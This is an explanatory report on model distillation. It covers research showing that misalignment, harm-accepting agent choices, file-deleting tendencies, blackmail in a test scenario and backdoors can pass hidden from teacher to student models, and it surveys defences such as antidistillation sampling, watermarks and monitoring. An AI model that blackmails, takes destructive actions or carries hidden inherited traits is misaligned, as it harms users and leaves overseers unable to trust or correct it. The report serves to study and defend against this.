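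If a distiller publishes its model's weights, other people can remove even carefully built safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with prompts and left the model's refusals intact. It treats the results as a lower limit on misuse because people who run the model themselves can remove those refusals.

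## Do the teacher's other dispositions carry over?

Training shapes a model's political leanings, the risks it takes as an agent and what it calls itself, as well as whether it refuses harmful requests. A student can pick up dispositions like these from a teacher's text that has no apparent connection with them. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student began as the same model, but people who buy a closed model's answers usually use them to train a different one. Only some dispositions carry over between unrelated models, and researchers cannot yet predict which.

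### Owls in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a GPT-4.1 model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They used a filter to keep only answers in a strict format, so the data contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these sequences and asked it about its favourite animal.

The work appeared in Nature in 2026. Nature Asia's accompanying press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12 percent of the time.

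More worrying traits spread in the same way. Students of a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful or malicious answers, became misaligned too, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened when students were trained on the teacher's step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, although the team kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning.

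To check whether the filters had missed something, Cloud and colleagues searched the data for traces of the traits, both by hand and with other language models, and could not reliably find any. They also tried students built on other models, and found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved set of weights. The signal thus seems to consist of patterns that affect only closely related models.

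A love of owls is a very simple trait, as the researchers acknowledged. But *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* reports that when a teacher was deliberately made less likely to refuse requests, up to 61 percent of that change passed to the student in this way. The teacher and student were again copies of one model.

### Why a shared start matters

A short calculation shows why training on unrelated data can pull a student towards its teacher. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*, a list with one number per weight. Let *J* be a matrix, a table of how much each output on the training data changes per small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*.

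The student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first step changes its weights by

Δ = *η* *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*,

where *η*, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. *J*<sup>T</sup> is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged, and it converts errors in the outputs into changes to the weights. To check whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply each entry of *d* by the matching entry of Δ and add the results. This sum, the inner product, is

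*d* · Δ = *η* *d*<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd* = *η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

‖*Jd*‖² is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's new weights make no difference to its outputs on the training data. Otherwise the student moves towards the teacher, whatever the data is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result for one sufficiently small training step. The text loss used in ordinary distillation behaves similarly on average, as long as the distiller keeps all the teacher's samples.

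In a simple example, a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its score for some number is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *b*. Owl training raises the teacher's *b* by 0.3, so *d* = (0, 0.3), and the teacher's number score also rises by 0.3. The student is trained only on the number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd* = (0.3, 0.3), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the student raises each weight by 0.03. This increases its liking for owls, although its training didn't involve owls. The inner product of *d* and the student's update is 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009, which is positive, as it must be. If training continues until the number scores match, both weights will have risen by 0.15, and the student will have gained half of the teacher's added liking for owls.

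A student of another design might have a number score of *a* − *b*. Training raises that score by increasing *a* and lowering *b*, which weakens the student's preference for owls. When the weights have different effects in the student than in the teacher, copying the teacher's numbers no longer guarantees that the student picks up the trait.

Even a shared start does not guarantee that every trait carries over, because the result concerns the weights as a whole. If liking for owls were *b* − 2*a* in both models, the teacher's liking would still have risen by 0.3, but the student's would fall by 0.03 on its first step.

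The team also showed the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues had taught a student to recognise a 3 without showing it one. This team's student learned to classify digits without seeing any handwritten digits or the teacher's scores for them.

A base model that a company builds itself and trains on Claude's answers does not share Claude's starting weights, so the calculation gives no reason to expect it to pick up Claude's hidden traits. A trait can pass between unrelated models only if the teacher's text contains some cue that the other model can also use.

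### Science answers from a callous teacher

Ordinary text apparently contains such cues. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of its task and the other to avoid it. On ManagerBench, where an agent chooses between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people, the harm-avoiding version took the safe option 56.3 percent of the time and the harm-accepting version 24.9 percent. Their scores for knowledge and reasoning were almost the same.

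Both versions then answered science and technology questions, step by step. The researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers. None of the data contained a harmful request or a refusal. The students still took on much of their teacher's attitude:

| Student | Safe choices, harm-avoiding teacher | Safe choices, harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
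|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 |

The two teachers differed by 31.4 points, so the students reproduced most of the gap. The larger student gap, in Qwen2.5-7B, is weaker evidence about unrelated models because Alibaba made both that model and its teacher, though from different base models. IBM's Granite is a better test and shows almost as large an effect.

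To find out what transmitted the attitude, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, the positions in an answer where the two teachers' most likely next tokens differed given the same preceding text. These made up only about 2 percent of positions and often involved ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When the students' training ignored those positions, the gap fell to 19.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Granite. Ignoring the same number of random positions did not noticeably shrink it. The divergence tokens therefore accounted for more than half of the effect for Granite, but less than half for Qwen.

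The effect also persisted when another model rewrote the answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still the more cautious one.

But when the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the effect was much weaker, and Granite's students barely differed. They did not establish why. The two attitudes also had no consistent effect on the students' compliance with openly harmful requests, so a student can become more willing to accept harm as an agent without refusing fewer such requests in conversation. The researchers had also trained the teachers to differ on exactly this trait, whereas the differences between two commercial models may be smaller or harder to isolate.

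### More data, clearer traits

Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, also used normal-looking text to pass on a positive view of subjects such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Stalin from one model family to another, though only under some conditions. Such text can hint at an opinion in ways any model might pick up. Numbers seem much less likely to carry anything between unrelated models.

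Yet Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, transferred traits between model families by using enough training examples. They told a Qwen teacher that it was Claude, GPT, Llama, Mistral or Qwen, had it write only numbers, and trained Google's Gemma on those numbers. With 100,000 examples, Gemma ranked the teacher's assigned identity first in all five cases. The Claude and GPT identities needed all 100,000 examples to rank first, while the Qwen identity needed only 20,000. Preferences for animals and plants also transferred between families, but more weakly and less consistently than between related models.

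The amount of data mattered within one family too. Only 2 of 16 animal preferences stood out clearly in the student with 1,000 examples, compared with 14 with 40,000. With the smaller set, a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. In another test, students of a teacher instructed to be evil gave unsafe answers 11 percent of the time after 10,000 rows of numbers and 34 percent after 40,000, compared with 2 percent for a student of an ordinary teacher.

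The researchers fixed the total number of training rows at 60,000 and found that students acquired the traits more clearly when more of the rows were distinct, so variety mattered, not just longer training. A distiller who checks a student trained on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale. R1's students trained on several times more examples than any of these students, but nobody has tested whether hidden traits keep getting stronger with real answers at that scale.

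### Agents that delete things

A disposition matters more when a model can act on it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to delete files and accounts whenever it could. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as generating reports. The researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained another copy of Llama on the rest.

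The researchers gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or take a milder step like archiving it. The student chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, against 1.2 percent for the original model. Part of this increase came from the teacher's very short plans rather than its tendency to delete, because a student that learns to act at once has less chance to inspect the situation first. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a control teacher on the same tasks in the same style, but with reversible actions. Its student chose a destructive action 6.9 percent of the time.

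The effect persisted when the agents could investigate before acting and the environment carried out their commands. The biased teacher's student destroyed something in 33.9 percent of these episodes, the control student in 11.2 percent and the original model in 6.4 percent. But results varied widely between training runs. In the single-step test, three students trained the same way scored 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent.

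The evidence for transfer to another model family is weak. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destruction 25.5 percent of the time, up from 16.2 percent before training, and one of its three runs ended below that initial rate. The 9-point increase is smaller than the 15-point increase in a Llama student whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks. Since the researchers ran no such control for Qwen, the increase may come from the style of the plans alone.

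In this study, the filter removed between 39 and 84 percent of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. Although each surviving plan looked harmless, the filter may have passed on information about the teacher through which tasks it left in. Dang and colleagues could not confirm this, and larger models showed the effect even when the filter removed little.

### When the teacher only gives scores

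Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spreads even through on-policy distillation, which never trains the student on the teacher's text. It spread more strongly this way than through text.

The teachers were Llama models fine-tuned on harmful answers to one kind of medical or sports question. Averaged over several kinds of question, these teachers gave coherent but unsafe, false or unhelpful answers 83.3 percent of the time. The students started from the same Llama model, which gave such answers 6.7 percent of the time, and trained on harmless questions about many subjects. Training on the teacher's filtered text raised the rate to 57.6 percent, and on-policy distillation raised it to 67.2 percent. In a related test with a Qwen model, discarding the student's own bad answers before the teacher scored them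 made no difference.

The training questions strongly affected how much misalignment the students acquired. When the students trained on mathematics problems, the rates reached only about 25 percent with either method. The teacher mostly determined which kinds of question the misalignment affected. These results suggest that a student trained only on mathematics and programming answers takes on less of the teacher's character than one trained on general conversation.

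Most people who copy a closed model still can't use this method, and the shared starting model may have made the effect larger. Tang and Yen tried the method with students from different base models and found gaps of 7 and 9 points in safe choices. These were well below the gaps from training on text, though they used different questions.

### Deleting the visible examples

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda studied traits that models already had, rather than traits installed for an experiment. They trained base models on a teacher's ordinary answers and found that traits such as expressing distress carried over. A trait generally carried over even when they deleted every example that showed it.

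A smaller replication used Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express despair when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. The student was a Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts. Another model removed every answer with even slight negative emotion from the training data, but the student still expressed more distress than a student trained on answers from Meta's Llama. Removing twice as many answers hardly reduced the distress, though it was much milder than Gemma's.

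Replacing answers worked better than deleting them. A newer Gemma model resorted to blackmail in nearly every run of a well-known test scenario, and training on its answers raised the rate in Nvidia's Nemotron from about 5 to 26 percent. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26 percent, but keeping them with another model's answers cut it to 9 percent. This trait did not carry over to every student either, since a smaller Qwen model trained on the same teacher's answers hardly ever resorted to blackmail.

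### Does Chinese censorship carry over?

American officials worry that models trained on the outputs of Chinese models could pick up Beijing's views. In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies how models work internally, reported a test in which this did not happen. The company trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on financial problems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher.

CTGT then asked 152 pairs of questions, one about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere (for example, the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor). Four other models scored the answers from 0 to 100. Gorlla, the company's founder, reported in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that DeepSeek's scores for the two kinds of question differed by 45 points on the core political pairs. Every student stayed within 1 point of the model it started from.

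The student started as an American model without DeepSeek's restrictions, and the test shows that it did not acquire them. No censorship was undone, despite the headline of Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Semafor notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

The small amount of data may be one reason. A passage from CTGT's write-up, quoted by a reader in the discussion of Gorlla's post, mentions 176 on-policy examples and 181 written answers. Dong's team often needed tens of thousands of examples before a trait became clear. CTGT's training data also covered one narrow field and contained nothing about China. The result should reassure a bank that wants to train a small financial model on DeepSeek's answers, but it is much weaker evidence for a developer who collects a million answers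 on every subject.

The replication of Engels and Nanda's work included a test of that second kind and got the opposite result. After training on 20,000 general answers from a Qwen model, a small Llama base model denied about 35 percent of documented facts on subjects that Beijing censors, up from 1 percent before. Only 4 of the examples touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and the student never saw those. Answers about politics in general may have passed on the attitude. The two tests differ in their models, the breadth of the questions and the amount of data, so they don't show which of these explains the opposite results.

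### Why some students claim to be Claude

Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes says it is Claude when asked in English what it is, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has sometimes claimed to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* (Zhong, 2026) shows that a student can learn to identify itself as its teacher even when the training data doesn't contain the teacher's name. Many people attribute such answers to careless distillation that left the name in the data.

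Zhong collected several models' answers to 1,000 everyday requests and removed every example that mentioned a model or a developer. After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, the base model OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude in 52.8 percent of its replies to questions about its identity, compared with 2.8 percent after training on human answers to the same requests.

The likely explanation is that the base model had already learned how Claude writes. Recent pre-training data contains many chatbot conversations, often labelled with the chatbot's name, so a model can learn which style goes with which name. When the model is then fine-tuned to write in Claude's style, it also gives the name it associates with that style. Three findings fit this explanation. The effect was stronger in base models with more recent training data. Students usually named older, much-discussed versions instead of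 their actual teacher. Answers from GPT-5.5, whose style had moved away from the one the base model had learned, had little effect.

Zhong tested this further by having another model rewrite Claude's answers in clipped caveman speech. The claims to be Claude almost disappeared in two of three students. Nearly half of the effect remained in the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, so something besides the surface style must have contributed. A follow-up experiment also suggests that style is not the only cause. When one model imitated another in its answers, students picked up some of the imitated style, but the identity they claimed still tended to be that of the model that wrote the text.

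Only 1,000 answers can change the name a model gives, and further training can easily suppress that name, which is one more reason not to treat it as strong evidence of copying. A new name also doesn't necessarily bring the teacher's opinions with it. Zhong trained an instruction-following Qwen model on Claude's answers until it claimed to be Claude 40 percent of the time, then asked it 20 politically sensitive questions about China. In all five replies on Taiwan, the student called the island an inalienable part of China, whereas Claude described its status as contested. This was a small, exploratory test with one training run per setting. In at least one case, a disposition carried over without the name. Removing all references to Gemma and Google stopped the Qwen student that had inherited Gemma's distress from claiming to be Gemma, but left it just as distressed.

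### Would a student be loyal to its teacher's developer?

Loyalty to a developer would be a more specific disposition than any of these. A student loyal to Anthropic would follow Anthropic's wishes, or protect its interests, even when the student's owner wanted something else. None of the experiments above tested for that. A student that calls itself Claude still takes its instructions from whoever runs it, and Anthropic has no connection to that person's computers that would let it give the student orders. A student that has become more cautious or more reckless may not behave as its owner wants, but that does not make it serve anyone else.

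A developer could try to plant loyalty on purpose, for example as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain phrase. The evidence on whether such behaviour survives distillation is mixed. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive mainly after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behaviour, though the researchers suspect the teacher had learned it too weakly. Tang and Yen cite other researchers who deliberately built backdoors that survived. Even if a backdoor survived, the developer would need to get the phrase to a model running on someone else's machines, for example through a web page that the model happens to read.

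The student's owner can also train it further after distillation. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students further with a well-behaved teacher, which brought them close to their original behaviour. Tang and Yen trained the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher on pairs of better and worse answers, and its share of safe choices rose from 28.0 to 65.5 percent. A Granite student of the unmodified teacher reached 72.5 percent after the same training, so some of the difference remained. When Tang and Yen instead fine-tuned the student on examples meant to make it safer, its share of safe choices fell to 4 percent. An owner can therefore change an inherited disposition substantially, but has to know that it is there and check that the correction worked.

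## Can a developer prevent or detect distillation?

A developer that sells a model's answers can try to protect them by revealing less of what the model writes, altering the answers so that models trained on them learn less well, looking for traces of the answers in other companies' models, or controlling who can use the model. These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown that any of them stops a determined distiller without making the answers worse for honest customers.

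### Revealing less

Hiding token probabilities does little harm to most customers, though some programs use them to estimate a model's confidence. A distiller then has only sampled text, which carries less information per example. Hiding the reasoning is worse for customers, because someone who sees only a summary cannot follow every step or find the one that went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all summarise it anyway. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code showing that Anthropic's Claude Code can also summarise what the model writes between tool calls.

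Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning protects against distillation less than it seems to. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared 3-billion-parameter Llama base models trained on a teacher's full reasoning with ones trained on text reconstructed from the teacher's summaries and final answers. The second group did worse immediately after imitation training, but after reinforcement learning the two groups scored about the same on two tests of harder mathematics. The researchers found similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, and told the companies before publishing.

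A control experiment suggests that the useful information came from the summaries, since training on text reconstructed without them didn't help. But the student models were small, and the experiments covered only mathematics. Some of the students trained on reconstructed text also did worse on an easier test, and in one setting a small gap reappeared after a second round of training.

A developer that also withheld the summaries could still reveal a good deal through its model's answers. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed reasoning using only questions and the visible answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then trained a student model with 1.5 billion parameters on it. That student scored 8.9 points higher on grade-school mathematics and 6.4 points higher on competition problems than a student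 trained on the answers alone.

For four teachers whose real reasoning is public, students trained on reconstructed reasoning did better at mathematics than students trained on the real reasoning in six of eight comparisons. Shen and colleagues also report better results in science, but these are weak evidence because every student scored below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing on GPQA, the science benchmark. The students trained on reconstructed reasoning were no safer than the others and usually less safe. An automatic classifier judged 9 to 16 percent of their responses to harmful requests safe, compared with 16 to 22 percent for students trained on the real reasoning.

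### Answers that teach badly

Instead of hiding text, a developer can spoil it as training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed changing how the teacher picks each token, so that it favours tokens that would harm a student. The developer doesn't know what student a distiller will use, so the method relies on a small stand-in, the proxy. For each possible next token *i*, it estimates the harm Δ<sub>*i*</sub>, which is how much a training step on that token would worsen the proxy's performance at some task, such as mathematics. The teacher then picks token *i* with a probability proportional to

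exp(log *p<sub>i</sub>*/*T* + *λ*Δ<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is its normal probability, *T* the temperature and *λ* the strength of the defence. When *λ* is zero, the teacher answers as usual.

Training the proxy on every possible token to measure the harm would take far too long. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. They compute once the direction *g* in which a change to the proxy's weights *θ* raises its loss on the task fastest, and save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a small distance *ε* that way. This copy is slightly worse at the task. The harm is then approximately

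Δ<sub>*i*</sub> = [log *q<sub>i</sub>*(*θ* + *εg*) − log *q<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*)]/*ε*,

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the proxy's probability for the token. If the worsened copy finds a token more probable than the original does, training on that token pushes a model towards the worsened copy. The shortcut works because, for small steps, the effect of the token on the task and the effect of the task on the token are the same inner product of two gradients. The developer has to run both copies of the proxy for each token the teacher writes.

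Suppose again that the teacher gives "blue" a probability of 0.7, "grey" 0.2 and "clear" 0.1, and the estimated harms are −1, 1 and 0, respectively. At a temperature of 1 and a strength of 0.5, "blue" falls to 0.50 and "grey" rises to 0.39. At a strength of 1, "blue" falls to 0.29 and "grey" rises to 0.60, so the teacher usually gives the worse answer, even to its customers.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. While the teacher was still 70 percent accurate, training on its answers made the student worse than not training on them. Raising the temperature instead, which also makes text worse for training, had this effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 percent.

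However, accuracy scores understate how much readers lose. In one sample, from a setting where the teacher was right 71 percent of the time, the question is about a painter's monthly sales. The teacher's final answer is correct, but its reasoning begins by repeating the word "fiber" and then includes an apology that its main role is to provide requests in a computer protocol. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should also measure how fluent and usable the reasoning remains.

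Other methods change the text after the teacher has written it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that training on rewritten reasoning cut a student's score on MMLU-Pro to about 10 percent. MMLU-Pro is a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question, so that is roughly the score from guessing. A version that replaced only 30 tokens per trace had little effect. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) concentrates the changes in a few influential passages and keeps the rest coherent, to make the changes harder to notice.

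### How strong is the distiller?

Most of these tests assume a distiller who sends each question once, keeps whatever comes back and trains on it. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies the distiller, and propose three things to state:

- **Query budget:** how many requests the distiller can send.
- **Data budget:** how many different questions the distiller has.
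- **Interface:** what the service lets a customer send and see, such as token probabilities or full reasoning, and what it does to an answer before delivery.

The two budgets differ because good questions are hard to find, while repeating one takes only another request. Work on the distiller's own computers doesn't count towards either budget, since the developer can't limit it.

Libon and colleagues then tested antidistillation sampling again, with the original models and 5,231 grade-school problems, at strengths that left the teacher at least 70 percent accurate. In the original tests, when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20 percent, the student's fell by about 40 percent. Simple cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the student's loss without extra requests. With twice as many requests as questions, the three weakest settings lost almost all their effect. When customers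 could also supply the first word of the answer and made enough requests, even the stronger settings nearly failed. Anthropic has removed that option from recent Claude models, but DeepSeek still offers it.

It is also fair to assume that the distiller can make extra requests, because a defence that makes a model wrong more often means honest customers have to ask again too. A model that is right 70 percent of the time on every question needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts to give a correct answer. Libon and colleagues gave the distiller the number of requests that an honest customer would need under each setting, so a limit strict enough to stop the distiller would also have stopped the customer. With that number of requests, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

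### After reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues add another assumption that favours the defender in most earlier tests, namely that the distiller stops after imitation. In practice developers usually go on to reinforcement learning, which needs only a student that sometimes succeeds. The team trained two small students on answers altered by antidistillation sampling, then gave them reinforcement learning. These are average scores on three mathematics tests:

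| Training text | Qwen 0.5B, after imitation | Qwen 0.5B, after reinforcement learning | Llama 3B, after imitation | Llama 3B, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered answers | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher 10% less accurate | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher 30% less accurate | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
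| Altered, teacher 86% less accurate | 13.1 | 34.3 | not tested | not tested |

The effect of the two milder settings vanished for the Qwen student. But this student scored only 0.3 points higher with unaltered answers than with no teacher, so the defence had hardly any benefit to remove. The Llama student did gain from unaltered answers, and the defence worked in that case. Llama students trained on altered answers scored lower than the one with no teacher.

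The paper tests only two defences, summaries and antidistillation sampling, and its title fits the evidence on summaries better. A better argument against antidistillation sampling is that it makes the developer's own model less accurate. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any developer would accept a model that is even 10 percent less accurate, and the Llama student did no worse at settings that reduced the model's accuracy by less than that.

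### Altering answers in secret

A developer could alter answers only for customers it suspects of distillation, which would avoid making the model worse for everyone. The joint advisory of September 2026 recommends this. *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to make subtle changes that reduce the training value of the outputs. The Next Web reports that companies would not tell the suspected distillers about the changes but would inform legitimate researchers.

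The plan has two advantages over closing accounts. A distiller who loses an account knows at once and can open another, but one who receives slightly worse answers may spend months training on them. The developer could also alter the answers much more than it could if the changes applied to everyone, because ordinary customers would be unaffected. Something similar may already exist. Libon and colleagues report that the leaked code of Claude Code contained a measure that silently added descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions, which would contaminate any record of its work.

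The Next Web objects that every customer the developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way to know. Even an accurate detector could wrongly flag many customers, because distillers are rare. If a service had a million accounts, 1,000 of them belonging to distillers, a detector that caught 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. If the developer closed those accounts, the honest customers would complain and could get them back. If it secretly altered their answers, an engineer might unknowingly build on faulty code, or a scientist on a faulty calculation.

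Secretly giving faulty answers may also fail to stop distillers, who routinely run code and check mathematical answers before training on them and would discard many of the faulty ones. Ordinary customers are less likely to check.

### Watermarks that survive training

A developer that can't stop distillation may still want to prove that it happened. One way is to watermark the model's text with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to make a pseudorandom selection of "green" tokens from the vocabulary at each position. The model slightly favours green tokens, and only someone with the key can tell which tokens were green.

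Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, asked whether this pattern passes to a student. They made a quarter of the vocabulary green at each position and added 3 to the raw scores of those tokens. This multiplies the tokens' weight by e³, or about 20, so if green tokens would normally have had 25 percent of the probability, they now have 87 percent. The boost rarely changes which token is chosen when the model is almost certain of the next one. About 100 tokens of watermarked text were enough to detect the watermark with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm.

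A student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same green tokens after the same words. The preference is too weak to see in a single answer, but a tester can detect it across many. Suppose the tester examines 225,000 of the student's tokens. Without a watermark, about 25 percent of them, or 56,250, would be green, with a standard deviation of 205. If 25.5 percent were green, there would be 1,125 more than expected. A difference that large, 5.5 standard deviations, would happen by chance about once in 50 million tests.

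In the experiment, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, and the researchers trained a model from the older Llama 1 family on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. The table gives the smallest share of watermarked text that they could reliably detect, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm:

| What the teacher's developer knows | With the student's weights | With only the student's answers |
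|---|---|---|
| Which answers it sold to the suspect | 1% | 1% |
| Nothing about the training data | 5% | about 10% |

Accused companies' models would thus be easiest to test when their weights are public. But when the researchers left out a step that removes repeated passages, the test falsely detected the watermark, with near certainty, in a student model that had not been trained on any watermarked text.

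A distiller can weaken the trace. Further fine-tuning on human-written text raised the probability of a chance result from about 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup>, which is still strong evidence. Rewording the teacher's answers before training would probably remove more of the trace, and Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing text often breaks its subtle patterns. A large amount of later reinforcement learning might also erase the trace.

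Watermarking has little effect on honest customers, but it doesn't make the text less useful for training. Students trained on watermarked and ordinary text had almost the same average benchmark scores. A positive test shows only that the student learned from the teacher's text. The student could carry the same trace whether its developer collected that text from public web pages or through fraudulent accounts.

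### Recognising a student by its habits

Watermarks can't help detect distillation from answers sold before the developer introduced them. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for natural similarities in how agents use tools. An agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so the fact that two models both call it isn't evidence of distillation. But some agents also look up the booking first to double-check. The researchers counted a tool as optional if only some of the successful models used it, and measured how often two models made the same optional choices. They combined this with measures of the order in which models use tools and how they reuse the results.

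One study compared 18 model versions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 customer-service tasks. Among the models from other companies, Moonshot's Kimi K2 in its reasoning mode was the most similar to Sonnet, at 82.7 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 83.0 percent, but Kimi K2 agreed with Sonnet slightly more often than Opus did on optional tools.

To check that the measure responds to distillation, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude's work. The Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A simpler measure rose for both, so it couldn't be used to identify which model had supplied the training data.

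The comparison covers one student and one teacher, and the differences among commercial models are small. Kimi K2 scored only about 3 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 79.5 percent, and without its reasoning mode Kimi K2 scored lower, at 77.9 percent. Similar training tasks or shared public data could also produce similar habits. Unlike the watermark test, the comparison doesn't give the probability that an independent model would score as high by chance. A high score is a reason to investigate a company, but it is much too weak to prove copying.

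### Controlling who asks

A single request rarely shows why the customer wants the answer. Javaheri and colleagues note that a mathematician may need every step of a proof, but so may a company collecting data to improve its own model. They expect more from defences that examine many related requests together. Such defences could also catch a company that uses a closed model to grade another model's answers, which may produce no reasoning for the developer to hide or alter.

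Developers already limit how much an account can use and look for accounts that act together. According to Edwards, the joint advisory tells them to watch for unusual accounts, usage out of proportion to a subscription, and requests at the volume of a large organisation. Identity checks make each new account more expensive to open. They also take time, require customers to share personal information, and may exclude innocent people who lack the right documents.

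Per-account limits do little when a campaign uses thousands of accounts. Anthropic's figures for the alleged Alibaba campaign come to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary customer could easily exceed. The developer has to recognize that the accounts belong together, and resellers make that harder. Javaheri and colleagues think companies mostly discover the connection after the distiller already has the answers.

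Small campaigns are even harder to spot. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that Google cited a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, a small fraction of what Anthropic reported. The *s1* student model made large gains in mathematics from only 1,000 examples. Monitoring therefore limits broad, repeated collection better than it protects one narrow skill.

Companies can detect more distillation if they compare records, since a distiller blocked by one may move to another. The joint advisory recommends that model developers, cloud providers and services that pass on requests share intelligence. The White House also plans to tell American companies about foreign attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Lawfare's commentators doubt that this plan will worry Chinese developers much. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,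 expects detection methods to become more sophisticated, Axios reports.

A developer can protect a model's answers most reliably by not selling them. It can limit this to one dangerous subject, as Anthropic does with filters that block many hacking questions to Claude Fable 5. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that these filters foiled a rival's attempt to collect hacking data. Because of the filters, some honest security researchers lose help with their work, but most customers never notice them.

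A developer can also withhold a whole model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The developer then loses most of the revenue, and nearly everyone who might benefit from the model goes without it. Withholding the model also does not stop others from developing the same abilities independently or distilling a slightly weaker model that is publicly available, as Z.AI may have done with GPT-5.5.

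### What customers pay for

Most of these defences also make the model less useful to customers. Customers pay for answers that are correct, complete and clear, and those qualities usually make the answers good training data too. Leaving steps out of a proof, for example, hurts a mathematician as much as a distiller. Competition makes the problem worse, because customers can switch to a company that protects its model less and explains more. The problem is smallest when the developer withholds something most customers don't need, such as help with advanced hacking, or uses a watermark that leaves the quality of answers almost unchanged.

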